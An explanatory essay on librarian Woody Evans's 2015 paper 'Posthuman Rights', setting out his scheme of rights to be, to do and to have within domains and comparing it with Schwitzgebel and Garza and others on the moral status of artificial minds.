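# Woody Evans on posthuman rights and personhood for artificial minds

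## Who Woody Evans is and what the main terms mean

Woody Evans is an American librarian and writer. Besides books and columns about libraries, he has published a few papers on transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities beyond their present limits. In *Posthuman Rights* (2015), the paper that deals most directly with rights, he asks what rights posthumans would have. By posthumans he means future beings whose capacities so exceed ours that they are no longer clearly human. He sorts rights into rights to be, to do and to have, and holds that their bearer can use them only inside some setting, such as a country or a church. Artificial minds are a minor part of the argument, and Evans gives machines no rights so long as they are "merely machines". He writes of a "posthuman person" but never defines personhood.

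### Career and writings

Evans has made his career in college and university libraries. He was at Tarrant County College in Texas when he published *Singularity Warfare* (2007), and the note from his 2011 book, reproduced on O'Reilly's *About the Author* page, lists him there as a public services librarian. By 2013 he was an assistant professor and librarian at Zayed University in Dubai. In 2014 he was back in Texas as a visiting arts and humanities librarian at the University of Texas at Arlington, and by 2015 he had joined Texas Woman's University. He gave the same affiliation in *Transhumanism (dot) Mil* (2019), which he signed K. Durwood Evans. According to the O'Reilly note, he had also worked for military and corporate organisations, which is relevant because he has written so much about armies.

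Much of his writing has nothing to do with posthumans. He wrote a column for the trade magazine *Library Journal* in 2007, and he publishes short stories and poems. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists his 2014 article on the politics of superheroes. He returned to superheroes a year later in the article on rights, where he used Superman to ask what very powerful beings owe to ordinary people.

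Evans's connection with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, consists of six pieces. Four are articles in its peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The first, *Singularity Warfare*, uses bibliometrics, the study of a literature by counting features of its publications, to measure how often words connected with transhumanism occur in military and government documents. *Singularity Terrorism* (2013) returns to military thinking, *Swarms Are Hell* (2013) argues against transhumanist warfare, and *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha* (2014) sets transhumanism against Zen. The last three articles are five or six pages each. In all four, Evans gave a college or university as his affiliation, not the institute. The other two pieces are essays published on the institute's website in 2016, "Cyberspace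 is the Child of the Industrial Age" and "Against Transhuman Separatism".

Evans published *Posthuman Rights* in *Teknokultura*, a Spanish journal of digital culture, rather than with the institute. The journal received it in April 2015 and accepted it that July under open peer review. In seven pages of argument, Evans mentions many things (Locke, Rousseau, animal rights, husbandry, a King of the Moon) but develops few of them, so the article is best read as a sketch of a theory.

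### *Information Dynamics in Virtual Worlds*

Four years earlier, Evans had written at much greater length about a different sort of artificial being, the avatar, a figure that represents a person on screen. His *Information Dynamics in Virtual Worlds* (2011), a 216-page book for librarians and students of new media, is about online environments such as Second Life, where people move around and talk through avatars. The first part, "Virtual Ontologies", opens with a chapter of theory, then sorts virtual worlds into games and non-games and discusses newcomers and their initiation. Its last two chapters cover where newcomers can find help, from official documentation to wikis, fan pages and newsgroups, and how a librarian might offer a service inside a virtual world.

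The second part, "Time Inworld", records Evans's visits to virtual worlds. In its introduction, which O'Reilly has online, he promises "play-by-play experiences" of his attempts to reach other people there and says he is not claiming to do formal ethnography. This limits what the part can establish, since it is one librarian's account of looking for conversation, without a sample or systematic method. Evans also wanted to suggest how virtual worlds would "molt into something new". Judging by the index, he had in mind phone apps and augmented reality, which fill the later pages.

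According to its publisher, the book treats virtual worlds as "real environments" and examines how the actors in them behave. This view has practical consequences for librarians, because a question asked through an avatar still comes from a person who wants the answer, and a library that ignores it has failed a patron. The abstract of the fifth chapter, which appears at the start of O'Reilly's *Info service inworld*, adds that research and information service inside virtual worlds affects the service that libraries give outside them. Evans argues that librarians belong in virtual worlds because those worlds are made of information. When it comes to handling information, he writes, librarians "have an unfair advantage over mere slumlords, pimps, and pushers". He uses these ideas to develop what the publisher calls a general theory of librarianship for virtual gaming worlds, along with recommended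 practices.

The final chapters discuss how conventional ways of judging information fail. Librarians teach readers to ask who wrote a text, what the writer's credentials are and who is responsible for the publication. Those questions would not work well in Second Life, where the person giving information may appear as a winged fox with an invented name and the best guide to a place may be an unsigned fan page. A reader there has to judge by other signs, such as whether the advice works or whether other users vouch for the person who gave it.

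The book also treats identity as a matter of how people present themselves. The opening chapter has a section on "gender and queering", the chapter on newcomers begins with "gendered initiation", and the index, also on O'Reilly, lists the philosopher Judith Butler, known for the view that people make gender by performing it, on a page that deals with avatars. The chapter on information service ends with a heading closer to the question of artificial minds, "Linden, Turing, and Kempelen's Turk". Linden Lab is the company that runs Second Life, Alan Turing proposed to test a machine by its conversation, and the Turk was an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a man hidden inside. All three names relate to whether there is a human being behind the figure one is talking to. Evans did not take up the separate question of whether a figure with nobody behind it could have rights until 2015.

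Evans took actor-network theory and transhumanism from the book into the article. The book's first chapter has sections on both, among what he calls his "theoretical moorings".

### The main terms

Actor-network theory, the approach of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, treats people, animals and objects alike as participants in social networks. A speed bump, one of Latour's examples, slows drivers much as a police officer would, so an account of the street that mentions only the humans cannot explain why the cars go slowly. In *Swarms Are Hell*, Evans applied the theory to military drones and wondered whether they would count under it as machines to which people had lent a social agency. In 2015 he also borrowed Latour's notion of a composition, a thing made up of its relations to other things, and applied it to posthumans and to rights.

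The theory is relevant to artificial minds because it removes the sharp line between social actors and mere equipment. This does not imply that equipment has moral standing, since the theory counts even a speed bump as a social actor, and nobody has obligations to a speed bump.

That further step requires a notion of personhood, the moral or legal status of a being that counts as a someone and can hold rights of its own. It is possible to have one status without the other. A limited company is a person in law, since it can own a building and sue its tenants, but few people would say that it is a someone whom one could wrong by winding it up. Evans uses the word "person" broadly and doesn't say what makes something a person. In *Swarms Are Hell* he attributes to transhumanists the view that "individual persons (whether human or non-human...)" should have the right to modify themselves. He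 adds the parenthesis to allow for "uplift", the idea of raising animals to something like human intelligence. In the 2015 article he refers to "us other (human) persons" when he contrasts humans with posthumans, which implies that posthumans are persons too.

Transhumanism has more than one definition. Evans takes his from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Evans's example is a woman with a radio chip in the back of her hand that opens electronic locks and pays for her coffee. She has a new power but is plainly still human. Evans had insisted in *Swarms Are Hell* that the movement also has moral content. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who traces its roots to rational humanism, and concluded that personal choice, liberty and general well-being are as much a part of transhumanism as the devices are.

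In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) instead identifies the core of the movement as the belief that the human mind reduces to information, something more basic than its biochemistry. If a mind is information, nothing obvious prevents one from running on a computer, so a transhumanist of the kind Farman describes has a reason to take artificial minds seriously. Huxley's formula provides no such reason. Evans does not add one, and his article on rights contains no theory of what a mind is.

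Evans again uses Bostrom's definition for "posthuman", which covers future beings whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". The woman with the chip would not qualify, but a descendant of hers who lived for thousands of years and could remember a library's worth of information might. The definition doesn't specify how much greater a being's capacities must be, or whether a posthuman would be a very advanced human or something else.

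Scholars of posthumanism have disagreed about that gap. In the transhumanist picture, according to *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024), humans will turn into posthumans as apes turned into humans, by moving along a single scale. Posthumanism in the stricter sense holds that becoming posthuman means becoming other, so that difference supersedes the human. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, more bluntly calls it a facile understanding that "we" used to be humans and are now becoming posthumans through technology, and he says the proper name for this view is transhumanism. Critical posthumanists like him want to question what people have meant by "human" all along, which they can do without waiting for technology to change humans.

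By this standard, Evans's 2015 article uses transhumanist vocabulary but has mixed sources. The definition comes from Bostrom, while much of the discussion of animals and objects relies on Latour and Donna Haraway, whose work critical posthumanists draw on heavily.

In his *Review of On Trans-humanism* (2022), published in *Prometheus*, Evans later suggested calling the posthuman who comes after the transhuman a "post-transhuman" or a "posthuman" with a superscript T. The journal dropped the T by mistake, which left the second name identical to the old ambiguous word. The copy in the Texas Woman's University repository carries a correction. The suggestion is sensible because it would let readers tell whether a writer means a future being or a way of thinking about present ones. It would also have made the title of Evans's 2015 article clearer.

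Evans reviewed *On Transhumanism* (2020), a short study by the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner of where transhumanism came from and how it relates to similar ideas. He found Sorgner's approach productive on balance but objected that it paid too little attention to "posthuman and ecosystemic sensibilities". Their deeper disagreement is over universal moral principles. As Nyholm summarises the book in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Sorgner rejects such principles and argues that everyone should be free to use technology in pursuit of a good life without interference. Evans also values that freedom, but he could hardly accept the rejection of universal principles, because his own account of rights starts from one.

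That starting point is natural rights, which a being holds independently of any law or custom. The standard example is the right to life. If there is such a right, a government that legalises the killing of a minority violates it and has no power to abolish it. Evans assumes that natural rights are universal and unchanging, though he allows that people may not have discovered all of them and may be wrong about some they think they have found. He doesn't argue for this assumption, and he sets aside the question of where rights come from. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, thought natural rights were nonsense, and a reader who agrees with him will disagree with Evans here.

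Civil rights are the rights that a particular society grants and enforces. For example, each state decides who may stand for public office and from what age, and it can change the rule. A person who crosses a border may lose the right to stand for office but keep the right to life.

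## Rights to be, to do and to have, and where they hold

Evans bases his three kinds of right on liberty. He opens *Posthuman Rights* with Rousseau's remark that a man who gives up his liberty also gives up his rights, and then treats the two words as near synonyms, at one point writing "rights / liberties". So for Evans, a being's rights are what it is free to be, to do and to have.

### The three kinds of right

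Rights to be cover existing and keeping or changing parts of one's identity. Rights to do cover actions, such as expressing an opinion or having children. Rights to have cover both owning things and having access to them, and Evans lists clean water, weapons and healthcare. He thinks rights to be and to do are more often natural and rights to have more often civil, because what people can have a right to depends on how much is available. Few would assert a right to gold, he says, because it is rare and nobody needs it to live. People do assert a right to water, and even to weapons for self-defence, arguing that their survival is at risk without them.

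Evans presents the scheme as a reworking of the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who held that people have natural rights to life, liberty and estate (in another version, to life, health, liberty and possessions). Life and health go under rights to be, liberty under rights to do, and possessions under rights to have. Evans admits that liberty fits awkwardly, since it is central to all three kinds of rights.

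The new headings are wider than the old ones. Locke's right to life protects people from being killed. Evans's right to be also includes changing one's identity, so unlike Locke's it covers someone who wants to become a different sort of being. Transhumanists call the freedom to change one's body morphological freedom, and they were campaigning on such matters at the time. In December 2015 Zoltan Istvan, the founder of the US Transhumanist Party, took a six-article Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the Capitol in Washington. *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (Fuller, 2016) starts from that event.

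The change to "estate" is larger, and Evans doesn't remark on it. Locke argued that someone who digs ore out of common land makes it his own through that work. The right to property he defended protects what people have already acquired, whereas water and healthcare are things that people may lack and want somebody to supply. The gold example obscures this difference. Hardly anyone thinks that others owe them gold, but Locke would have said that a miner may keep the gold he has dug. Evans includes both the miner's right and the right to healthcare among rights to have, although the miner's right only requires other people to leave him alone, while a patient's right to healthcare requires a doctor to treat them.

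He also argues that the three kinds depend on one another. People need water to go on existing, so a right to have supports a right to be. He writes that a right to farm is "predicated on" the right to have food. This could mean that the right to food justifies the right to farm, or that people cannot farm without food. The passage Evans quotes from Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) fits the second reading. Berlin wrote that to offer political rights to people who are half naked, illiterate, underfed and diseased "is to mock their condition", since they need medical help or education before they can use more freedom.

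Evans calls the whole set a "three-dimensional field of liberties", in which each being has a position. This is best taken as a figure of speech, because he gives the axes no scale and mostly describes beings as having a right or lacking it, which would allow only eight positions. Positions along geometric axes can also vary independently, and Evans has just argued that his three kinds of right do not.

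### Domains

A right also needs a domain, a setting in which its bearer can use it. Evans starts with natural and civil rights, and takes from Thomas Paine the view that all civil rights rest on natural ones. Every country has its own civil rights, and other domains might exist only among computer hackers, within a military order, or in a canoe on a private lake. Evans calls the number of domains infinite and "uncountable", by which he seems to mean only that nobody could finish listing them.

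Evans asks whether natural rights are the only universal domain and whether they are embedded in all the others, but puts both questions outside the article's scope. The second is hard to leave unanswered. If natural rights are embedded in every domain, the owner of the canoe may decide who paddles but may not leave a passenger to drown. Otherwise, the rules of the canoe might also determine whether the owner may let a passenger drown. Evans's assumption that natural rights are universal seems to commit him to the view that they are embedded in every domain.

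Animals are Evans's main example of beings with rights in some domains and not in others. He says they may have natural rights, but it is hard to think of any civil right that a society has granted them. The law protects animals from torture, but they cannot hold public office. He acknowledges two possible exceptions, Caligula's horse Incitatus and Duke, a dog who stood as a joke candidate in Cormorant, Minnesota.

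Eligibility for public office is a strict test for civil rights, since five-year-olds, like animals, cannot stand for election, yet they have many civil rights. If animals had any civil rights, legal protection from cruelty seems like the kind they would have. Evans could answer that the law also protects historic buildings, and no one concludes that a cathedral has rights. But a cathedral cannot suffer, and legislators who ban the torture of animals presumably do so for the animals' sake.

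Evans then turns to Donna Haraway, an American scholar of science and of relations between humans and animals, who doubts that "rights" is a useful category here. She thinks talk of animal rights leads people to ask how similar animals are to us and to offer them "honorary membership in the expanded abstraction of the Human". She suggests that thinking about labour might serve both humans and animals better. Evans concludes that animals could have rights to be, to do and to have within a domain of labour rights. He says he is pushing her suggestion, but he reverses part of it, because Haraway offered labour as an alternative to rights and he treats it as another domain in which animals can have them.

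The result is still useful. Evans gives no example of an animal's labour rights, but a guide dog would be a good one. It may enter restaurants that don't allow other dogs, and one could argue that its years of work entitle it to rest and a decent retirement. Neither right depends on how closely the dog resembles a person.

### The woman with the chip and the stigma

Evans explains domains most fully through a thought experiment about the woman whose radio chip opens locks and pays for her coffee. She helped develop the chip, which also generates rhythmic beats that relieve stress, and had a surgeon implant it in her right hand. In her left palm she has a stigma, a wound like those of the crucified Christ, which appeared spontaneously and miraculously. It signifies her *theosis*, the Eastern Christian term for a person's growing union with God.

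Her transhumanist association rewards her for her work on the chip and for her "gumption and gall" in putting it into her own body. She may call the association to order, sanction its members, smoke in the boys' room and take its money for conferences abroad. Because of the stigma on her other hand, her church lets her lead prayer and own and wear a liturgical vestment. She is also the only woman in the church who may go behind the "neon iconostasis", Evans's version of the screen of icons that closes off the sanctuary in an Orthodox church.

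Evans labels only the church's rights by kind. The table sorts the rest by his definitions, and adds one civil right, residence, for which he has no example.

| Kind of right | Natural rights | Civil rights | The association | The church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be | To exist | To live in the country | To be in the boys' room | To be behind the iconostasis |
| To do | To express opinions, to have children | To stand for public office | To call the association to order, to sanction members | To lead prayer |
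| To have | Clean water, because survival depends on it | Healthcare, where the state provides it | Money for conferences abroad | A liturgical vestment |

The meaning of "to be" changes along the top row. As a natural right it means to exist. In the church it means to be in a certain place or, as Evans also puts it, "in the context of a church office". The woman on the other side of the screen still existed. Rights to do and to have keep roughly the same sense from one domain to the next, but the right to be covers existence, identity, location and rank.

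### Rights as compositions

Evans concludes from this case that the woman's rights are compositions in Latour's sense. In the association they are composed of "silicon, bravery, willfulness, and ingenuity", and in the church of "grace, sex, prayer, and blood". On this view, such a right lasts only while certain things stay connected, so she does not carry it everywhere as she does her height. Her right in the association needs a chip, the courage to implant it, and a club that admires both. Her sex is in the second list because the right to go behind the screen is an exception to a rule about women.

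Both lists leave out the people who grant the rights. Evans says explicitly that the association and the church grant them, and without members to obey her or a congregation to pray with her, the woman would have only a chip and a wound. An actor-network theorist would normally include those people in the account, alongside the silicon and the blood.

Evans adds that "we do not know" whether her rights in the church would change if the stigma disappeared. If blood is literally part of what the rights are made of, losing it should at least alter them, but they need not change if the wound only prompted the church's decision. Evans uses "composition" for both cases, so the term describes how her rights came about better than it predicts when they would end.

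Evans said earlier that the three kinds of right are "not inherently relational", meaning they need not depend on relationships with other people in a community, though they may become relational in some contexts. This is hard to reconcile with his later suggestion that rights are compositions. But he applies that suggestion to rights "as we experience them", so a natural right could still exist apart from any community, even if people experience rights only in the mixed, local forms that communities give them.

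### The open peer review

The article's first page gives a web address for its open peer review. Under the journal's present policy, described in Teknokultura's *Peer Review Process*, at least two outside reviewers assess a paper without knowing who wrote it, and the journal publishes their reports on accepted articles without the reviewers' names.

Teknokultura's *Open peer review. Vol.16 N.2* reproduces two reviewer reports on a later article, Steve Coulter's "Cyborgs in the Panopticon". One reviewer found some of its arguments speculative or unsupported, and could not tell whether Coulter thought cyborgs already existed or were still to come. A note adds that the text changed significantly before publication. Evans's use of "access" raises a similar question of clarity. His reviewers may have asked for a definition during the ten and a half weeks between submission and acceptance, but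 the published text does not include one.

### Having a right and being able to use it

The word matters because the article's central claim depends on it. Evans writes in the abstract that rights "may be universal and constant", but that people can gain access to them only within "a matrix of relative cultural dimensions". The Spanish abstract loses this contrast by presenting the second half as an addition to the first. The claim makes sense only if someone can have a right without being able to use it. Otherwise, a right that people can access in some cultures but not in others is not universal.

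Berlin drew this distinction a few lines after the passage that Evans quotes. An Egyptian peasant, he wrote, needs clothes or medicine before he needs personal liberty, but the freedom he needs is "identical with that of professors, artists, and millionaires". Poverty affects only what the peasant can do with that freedom and how much he cares about it. Continuing the quotation would have given Evans a better argument for his thesis than the one he gives.

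For Berlin, people lack political liberty only when other human beings prevent them from reaching a goal. Someone who can't jump ten feet in the air, or who can't read because he is blind, is not a victim of coercion. Whether a poor man is unfree or merely unable therefore depends on whether other people's arrangements have made him poor. Evans's "access" covers both inability and unfreedom. A farmer whose crop fails and a woman whom the priests keep out of the sanctuary both lack access to something, but only the woman is unfree in Berlin's sense.

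Evans also fails to separate having a right from using it in his own examples. He says that before the stigma, the woman had no right to be behind the iconostasis, which treats a lack of access as a lack of the right. Later he imagines a posthuman so altered that she cannot move or communicate and smells strongly of pickled fish, and says that her society "may (wrongly) deny" her the right to run for office. If the denial is wrong, she presumably has some claim to the right already. A community grants both rights, but its refusal means in the first case that the right does not exist and in the second that someone is violating it.

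Evans's best reply would be that the two women are in different positions. The posthuman's society already lets people run for office and turns her away for a bad reason, while the church had never admitted any woman behind the screen. Paine's *Rights of Man* could also help him. Paine separated natural rights that individuals can exercise by their own power, such as freedom of thought, from those that they possess fully but need society to enforce. The second kind is very nearly a universal right with relative access. But Paine's distinction applies only to natural rights and those based on them, so it doesn't cover the right to smoke in the boys' room, which is neither universal nor constant.

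Evans also counts natural rights as a domain, which raises a further difficulty. If people can use rights only within cultural settings, and nature is not one, then nobody can use a right in the domain of natural rights alone. An animal with only natural rights could not use them. Evans could say that such rights still give humans a reason to change their laws, which seems correct. But natural rights would then be a standard for judging the other domains, and listing them beside the church and the canoe would be misleading.

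### Club privileges and natural rights

A place in the boys' room and a right to life may be different sorts of thing. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers used "right" for several different relations. A claim puts someone else under a duty, so my right not to be assaulted means you must not assault me. A privilege is only the absence of a duty to refrain. A power is an ability to change other people's legal position. By analogy, the woman's permission to smoke is a privilege and her authority to sanction members is a power, while a right to life is a claim against everybody. Evans sorts rights by what their holders may be, do or have, so he groups smoking with sanctioning and does not record who owes what to whom.

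The two also differ in whether a vote to abolish them would wrong the woman. If the association voted at its next meeting to end the smoking privilege, she might be annoyed, but it is hard to see how anyone would have wronged her. A parliament that voted to end her right to life would wrong her, however large the majority.

Evans might answer that he never said these rights are equally important, only that they share a form, and that the name of the domain shows the difference. He could also use Paine's idea of a foundation and say that the association's privileges rest on its members' natural freedom to form a club and run it as they like. This seems right for the association but works less well for the church, because the congregation's religious freedom supports the rule that keeps women out of the sanctuary as firmly as it supports the exception for one of them. That freedom explains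 why the church may make rules, but it doesn't settle whether this rule wrongs the women who have no stigma.

### Where rights come from

To settle that, one would want to know why people have rights, a question Evans sets aside in his abstract. A short article can reasonably limit its scope, but this omission affects the rest of the article. He concedes that people may believe in eternal rights "which turn out not to be", but he offers no way to find out which ones. Suppose two people disagree about whether bearing arms is a natural right. The closest the article comes to a test is whether survival depends on it, and anyone who relied on that test would already be assuming that rights come from needs.

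Locke argued that people may not destroy one another because they are all the workmanship of God. This was meant to explain both why they have rights and why they have them equally. Evans uses Locke's list of rights without this explanation.

In Evans's defence, people often agree about rights while disagreeing about their source. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, used to say that its supporters agreed on the list of rights provided nobody asked them why. If believers and atheists could endorse the same declaration, Evans can reasonably discuss the structure of rights without first deciding where rights come from.

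That defence works when everyone already knows whose rights are at issue. The supporters of the Declaration did not have to decide whether it covered hens or hammers, but Evans asks, "What category of entity does not have BGR?" (BGR is his abbreviation for rights to be). If rights come from the capacity to suffer, hens have them and hammers do not. If they come from reason, hens probably do not have them either. If merely existing is enough, hammers also have a right to go on existing, and Evans needs another reason to deny them that right.

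## Which machines and posthumans could hold rights, and what they would owe

Evans denies all rights to the robots and programs of 2015 in a single paragraph after his discussion of animals. Haraway, in a passage on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, had described how people reserve the words "murder" and "respond" for humans and use "kill" and "react" for other living things. Evans thinks people draw such lines because they feel for animals but cannot yet bring themselves to give them rights. He says robots cause less discomfort, and we still understand them as machinery.

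### Machines

Evans argues that robots, expert systems and neural networks are tools. Some imitate living beings, as the Japanese virtual singer Hatsune Miku does, but they still share "some essential qualities with wheels and hammers". In his view, nobody consciously engages with them as agents or social actors. He concludes that as long as they are "merely machines", they have no rights in any domain, whether natural rights or the privileges of a club.

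The comparison with hammers proves little, since a human arm also shares some qualities with a hammer. The remaining claim, about engagement, was already doubtful in 2015, because Miku had performed to halls full of fans who sang along with a projection. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) describe ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that imitated a psychotherapist with a small stock of templates. Some users felt that it understood them and talked to it for long periods. If engagement were enough to give a thing rights, ELIZA would have had a fair claim to some. After seeing ASIMO, a small walking robot made by Honda, at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot its head off, though he might rather enjoy taking a shotgun to his laptop.

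Evans doesn't say whether a machine would have to become conscious to be more than "merely" a machine, or whether people would only have to start treating it as someone. His mention of hammers suggests the first, but the reason he gives, that nobody engages with machines as agents, suggests the second. The difference matters for Miku because her fans can treat her as a performer but cannot make her conscious.

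Evans admits that his claim conflicts with actor-network theory, in which machines are social actors. If the theory is right, his stated reason for excluding them fails, although being social actors in that sense would not give them rights either. He does not resolve the disagreement, and says only that people will in future "have to wrangle with" recognising rights for artificial life forms.

### Posthumans and recognition

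Evans writes that posthumans "certainly" have natural rights, even if they turn out to be less human and more animal or machine. On this view, a person with machine parts keeps her natural rights but a mere machine has none, and it is hard to draw a line between the two. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine replacing a small part of a person's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology exactly as the old one did. She surely keeps her rights. A surgeon could repeat the operation until nothing natural was left, and at no step would she seem to lose them.

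Some philosophers doubt that artificial parts could preserve her consciousness. But if the parts did preserve it, Evans would presumably count her as a posthuman with natural rights. A machine built from scratch to the same design would then differ from her only in its history and relationships, and Evans would have to explain why those matter so much.

For Evans, a posthuman has a civil right only if her society recognises enough humanity in her and a human in her place would also have that right. The cyborg who cannot move or communicate and smells of pickled fish fails the first condition. Her neighbours might keep her out of public office by law or, if the law lets her serve, through social pressure or violence. Evans illustrates the second condition with a gay posthuman who is not very cyborgised and lives in a Persian village. She may be unable to marry there "because she is gay, not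 because she is a gay cyborg". A posthuman who passes for human faces the same prejudices as humans.

This is a plausible prediction, but it makes civil rights depend on local prejudice. Evans calls the first refusal wrong but doesn't say the same of the second. His own conditions give him no grounds to, because a gay human in that village has no civil right to marry either. To say the village wrongs both of them, he would need a standard that doesn't depend on what the village recognises. Natural rights could be that standard, but he never says whether they include marriage.

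The conditions also fit badly with actor-network theory, which he borrows. He credits the theory with showing that nobody can sensibly sort the elements of a network into human and non-human, but a society has to do that sorting when it decides whether a posthuman is human enough to run for office.

Even people who look forward to posthumans attach conditions to robot rights. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, describes a 2005 survey in which 70% of members of the World Transhumanist Association supported human rights for robots that think and feel like human beings "and aren't a threat to human beings". This condition would hold robots to a stricter standard than humans, because dangerous people keep most human rights, even in prison.

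### Becoming too alien

Evans says posthumans' natural rights "only become threatened" if posthumans grow too alien for humans to comprehend, and that posthumans "must not become more alien to humans than animals or machines are". Since he takes natural rights to be unchanging, "threatened" presumably means that people are likely to violate them. The second remark sounds more like a condition that posthumans have to meet to keep their rights.

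Whichever he means, animals and machines do not share a single level of alienness. On his account, animals may have natural rights and machines have none, so a posthuman as alien as "animals or machines" could belong with either. Machines are also not always more alien than animals, since a mechanic can understand an engine completely but nobody knows what it is like to be a bat.

Leaving machines out of the sentence would solve part of the problem, but comprehension would still be a poor test because we would often fail to understand a mind with capacities far beyond ours. The test would make natural rights least secure for those who were most clearly posthuman.

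### What posthumans would owe

Evans expects people to argue more and more about what posthumans owe to "regular folks". He starts with animals. Nobody is shocked when even a good cat scratches a child, so he sets aside what animals owe us and asks what we owe them. He then imagines that posthumans regard humans as humans regard animals.

Evans calls what the stronger party owes husbandry, a word he traces to the Old Norse *husbondi*, the master of a house. A good husband in this sense has a right and a responsibility to care for his household, his land and everyone who lives there. He must help them thrive as well as survive, and merely producing more hens more efficiently does not count as thriving "for henhood".

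Evans gives the example of his father, who had three acres. His father owed it to the neighbours not to foul the land, and to the uncles to help cut firewood in the summer. He also owed it to the forest not to cut too many trees, which was in his interest because the family would need firewood the next year. The example shows how duties to different parties can support one another, but it should not reassure humans much, because a posthuman who needed nothing from us would lack the father's practical reason for restraint. Only the duty to the forest itself would remain, and Evans gives no argument for that duty.

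Husbandry is also a relationship between a master and his dependants. A farmer may care about his hens, but he still decides where they live. Evans thinks it would be wrong for gods to leash humans, although we rightly leash dogs to keep them out of traffic. But if posthumans were as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, they would see dangers that we could not, and a leash might save our lives. He needs to explain why the gap between dogs and humans permits a leash if the gap between humans and gods does not.

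Schwitzgebel and Garza mention, without committing to it, an idea that would help Evans. Rationality might work as a threshold, so that all beings above it have equal status however far above it they are. Humans can weigh reasons and decide how to live, which dogs cannot do to anything like the same degree. On this view, even a god could warn us about a danger but would have to let us decide whether to take the risk.

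Humans will also relate to posthumans as their makers. Evans says that posthumans are not our property in the way hens have become. He calls the posthuman "the child of the human", but one that is an adult from the moment it exists, with adult rights and responsibilities. This description fits a being that somebody designs and builds, but not a woman who becomes posthuman over decades of enhancement, since she was already an adult.

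One would expect the parents of a newly made being to bear the heavier duties, and Schwitzgebel and Garza draw that conclusion for artificial minds. They describe a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $10 a month to maintain. Its owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. In their view, anyone who creates such a mind owes it more than they would owe a human stranger. They concede that an AI with mature judgement from birth would be less like a child, and Evans's posthuman is such a case. But its makers would still be responsible for having chosen much of its character, perhaps including how happy it usually feels.

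### Rights paired with duties

Evans pairs rights with responsibilities in every domain except that of natural rights. He says that no creature is responsible simply for existing, but that everyone must use their rights appropriately in a particular domain. His example is a deacon, who might be a man, a cyborg or a cat and would have duties in a particular church. The cat is a strange choice because, a few pages earlier, he did not expect even a good cat to refrain from scratching a child.

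Babies are a more serious difficulty for Evans, who places both the right and the duty on the same being. That works for deacons, but a baby can own property and hold a nationality without owing anybody anything. In Hohfeld's scheme, the duty falls on other people, who must keep out of the baby's house.

Evans also leaves unclear whether a posthuman who neglected her duties would lose her rights. He writes in the abstract that posthumans' rights will be "dependent on human and posthuman responsibilities", and the Spanish version has the same meaning. But in the article itself he says that humans must recognise those rights "whether posthumans have responsibilities toward humans or not". He even makes responsibilities depend on rights there, saying that posthumans' natural and civil rights must be recognised before they can have any responsibilities in the civil domain.

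The two statements could be consistent if the abstract is about using rights, which depends on other people doing their part. But that reading gives a posthuman's own duties no clear role. The article is the better guide to Evans's view, because he thinks the immobile cyborg's society wrongs her even though she could hardly carry out any duties.

Finally, Evans imagines a domain for posthumanity, where relations with humans would heavily favour humans at first. If posthumans grew in number or power, they might favour themselves at humans' expense, as humans now favour themselves over animals and machinery. He jokes about a King of the Moon who makes everyone else his "Moon Butlers".

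Evans predicts this but does not condone it, given what he says about gods and leashes. But nothing in his account of domains would stop the king. If the members of a domain grant its rights, the king and his court can grant themselves a right to butlers. Only natural rights could forbid it, and Evans leaves open whether they hold inside every domain.

### Properties and relationships

Schwitzgebel and Garza do not make rights depend on recognition. Their main argument has two premises. The first is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that there could be AIs that do not differ from human beings in any relevant way. Together, they imply that some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to ours.

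Only psychological and social properties are relevant, so a silicon brain matters only if it changes how its owner thinks, feels or relates to others. Under the first premise, the neighbours of the pickled-fish cyborg would be prejudiced unless they could name a relevant difference that justifies how they treat her, and her smell is not one. Her inability to communicate might be a fair objection to making her mayor, but not to treating her as a person.

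Schwitzgebel and Garza grant no rights to any existing machine, and they assume that ASIMO and ELIZA were no more conscious than a laptop. They therefore agree with Evans about the machines of 2015. But they go further about future machines, and argue that one with a human capacity for thought, joy and suffering would deserve moral consideration even if everyone still thought of it as a tool.

Relational accounts grant moral consideration according to how an entity "is treated in actual social situations and circumstances", in the philosopher David Gunkel's words. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, name Gunkel and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh as influential advocates of this approach. According to the Sentience Institute, Coeckelbergh still lets an entity's features serve as criteria but holds that people attribute moral consideration within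 social relations.

The contrast is only partial, because Schwitzgebel and Garza also let relationships such as parenthood and citizenship count towards moral status. They allow that other people's opinions of a being's status might count too, "though worryingly so". Evans's view has elements of both approaches. He treats posthumans' civil rights, but not natural rights, as dependent on others' approval, and his stated reason for excluding machines is that people do not engage with them as agents.

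Relational accounts have trouble when people respond to the wrong things. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine ASIMO and a human stranger falling overboard together. A passenger saves the robot, which is cute and cries out that it is dying, and the stranger drowns. The pickled-fish cyborg is the opposite case, a person whom others find repellent. It is hard to explain what is wrong in either case without mentioning what the robot and the cyborg are like inside.

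Nobody can be sure of observing inner properties. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) expects engineers to build systems that people could reasonably regard either as persons, meaning beings that deserve the same sort of moral consideration as humans, or as falling far short. He also considers the right type of consciousness crucial, and experts disagree about which beings are conscious.

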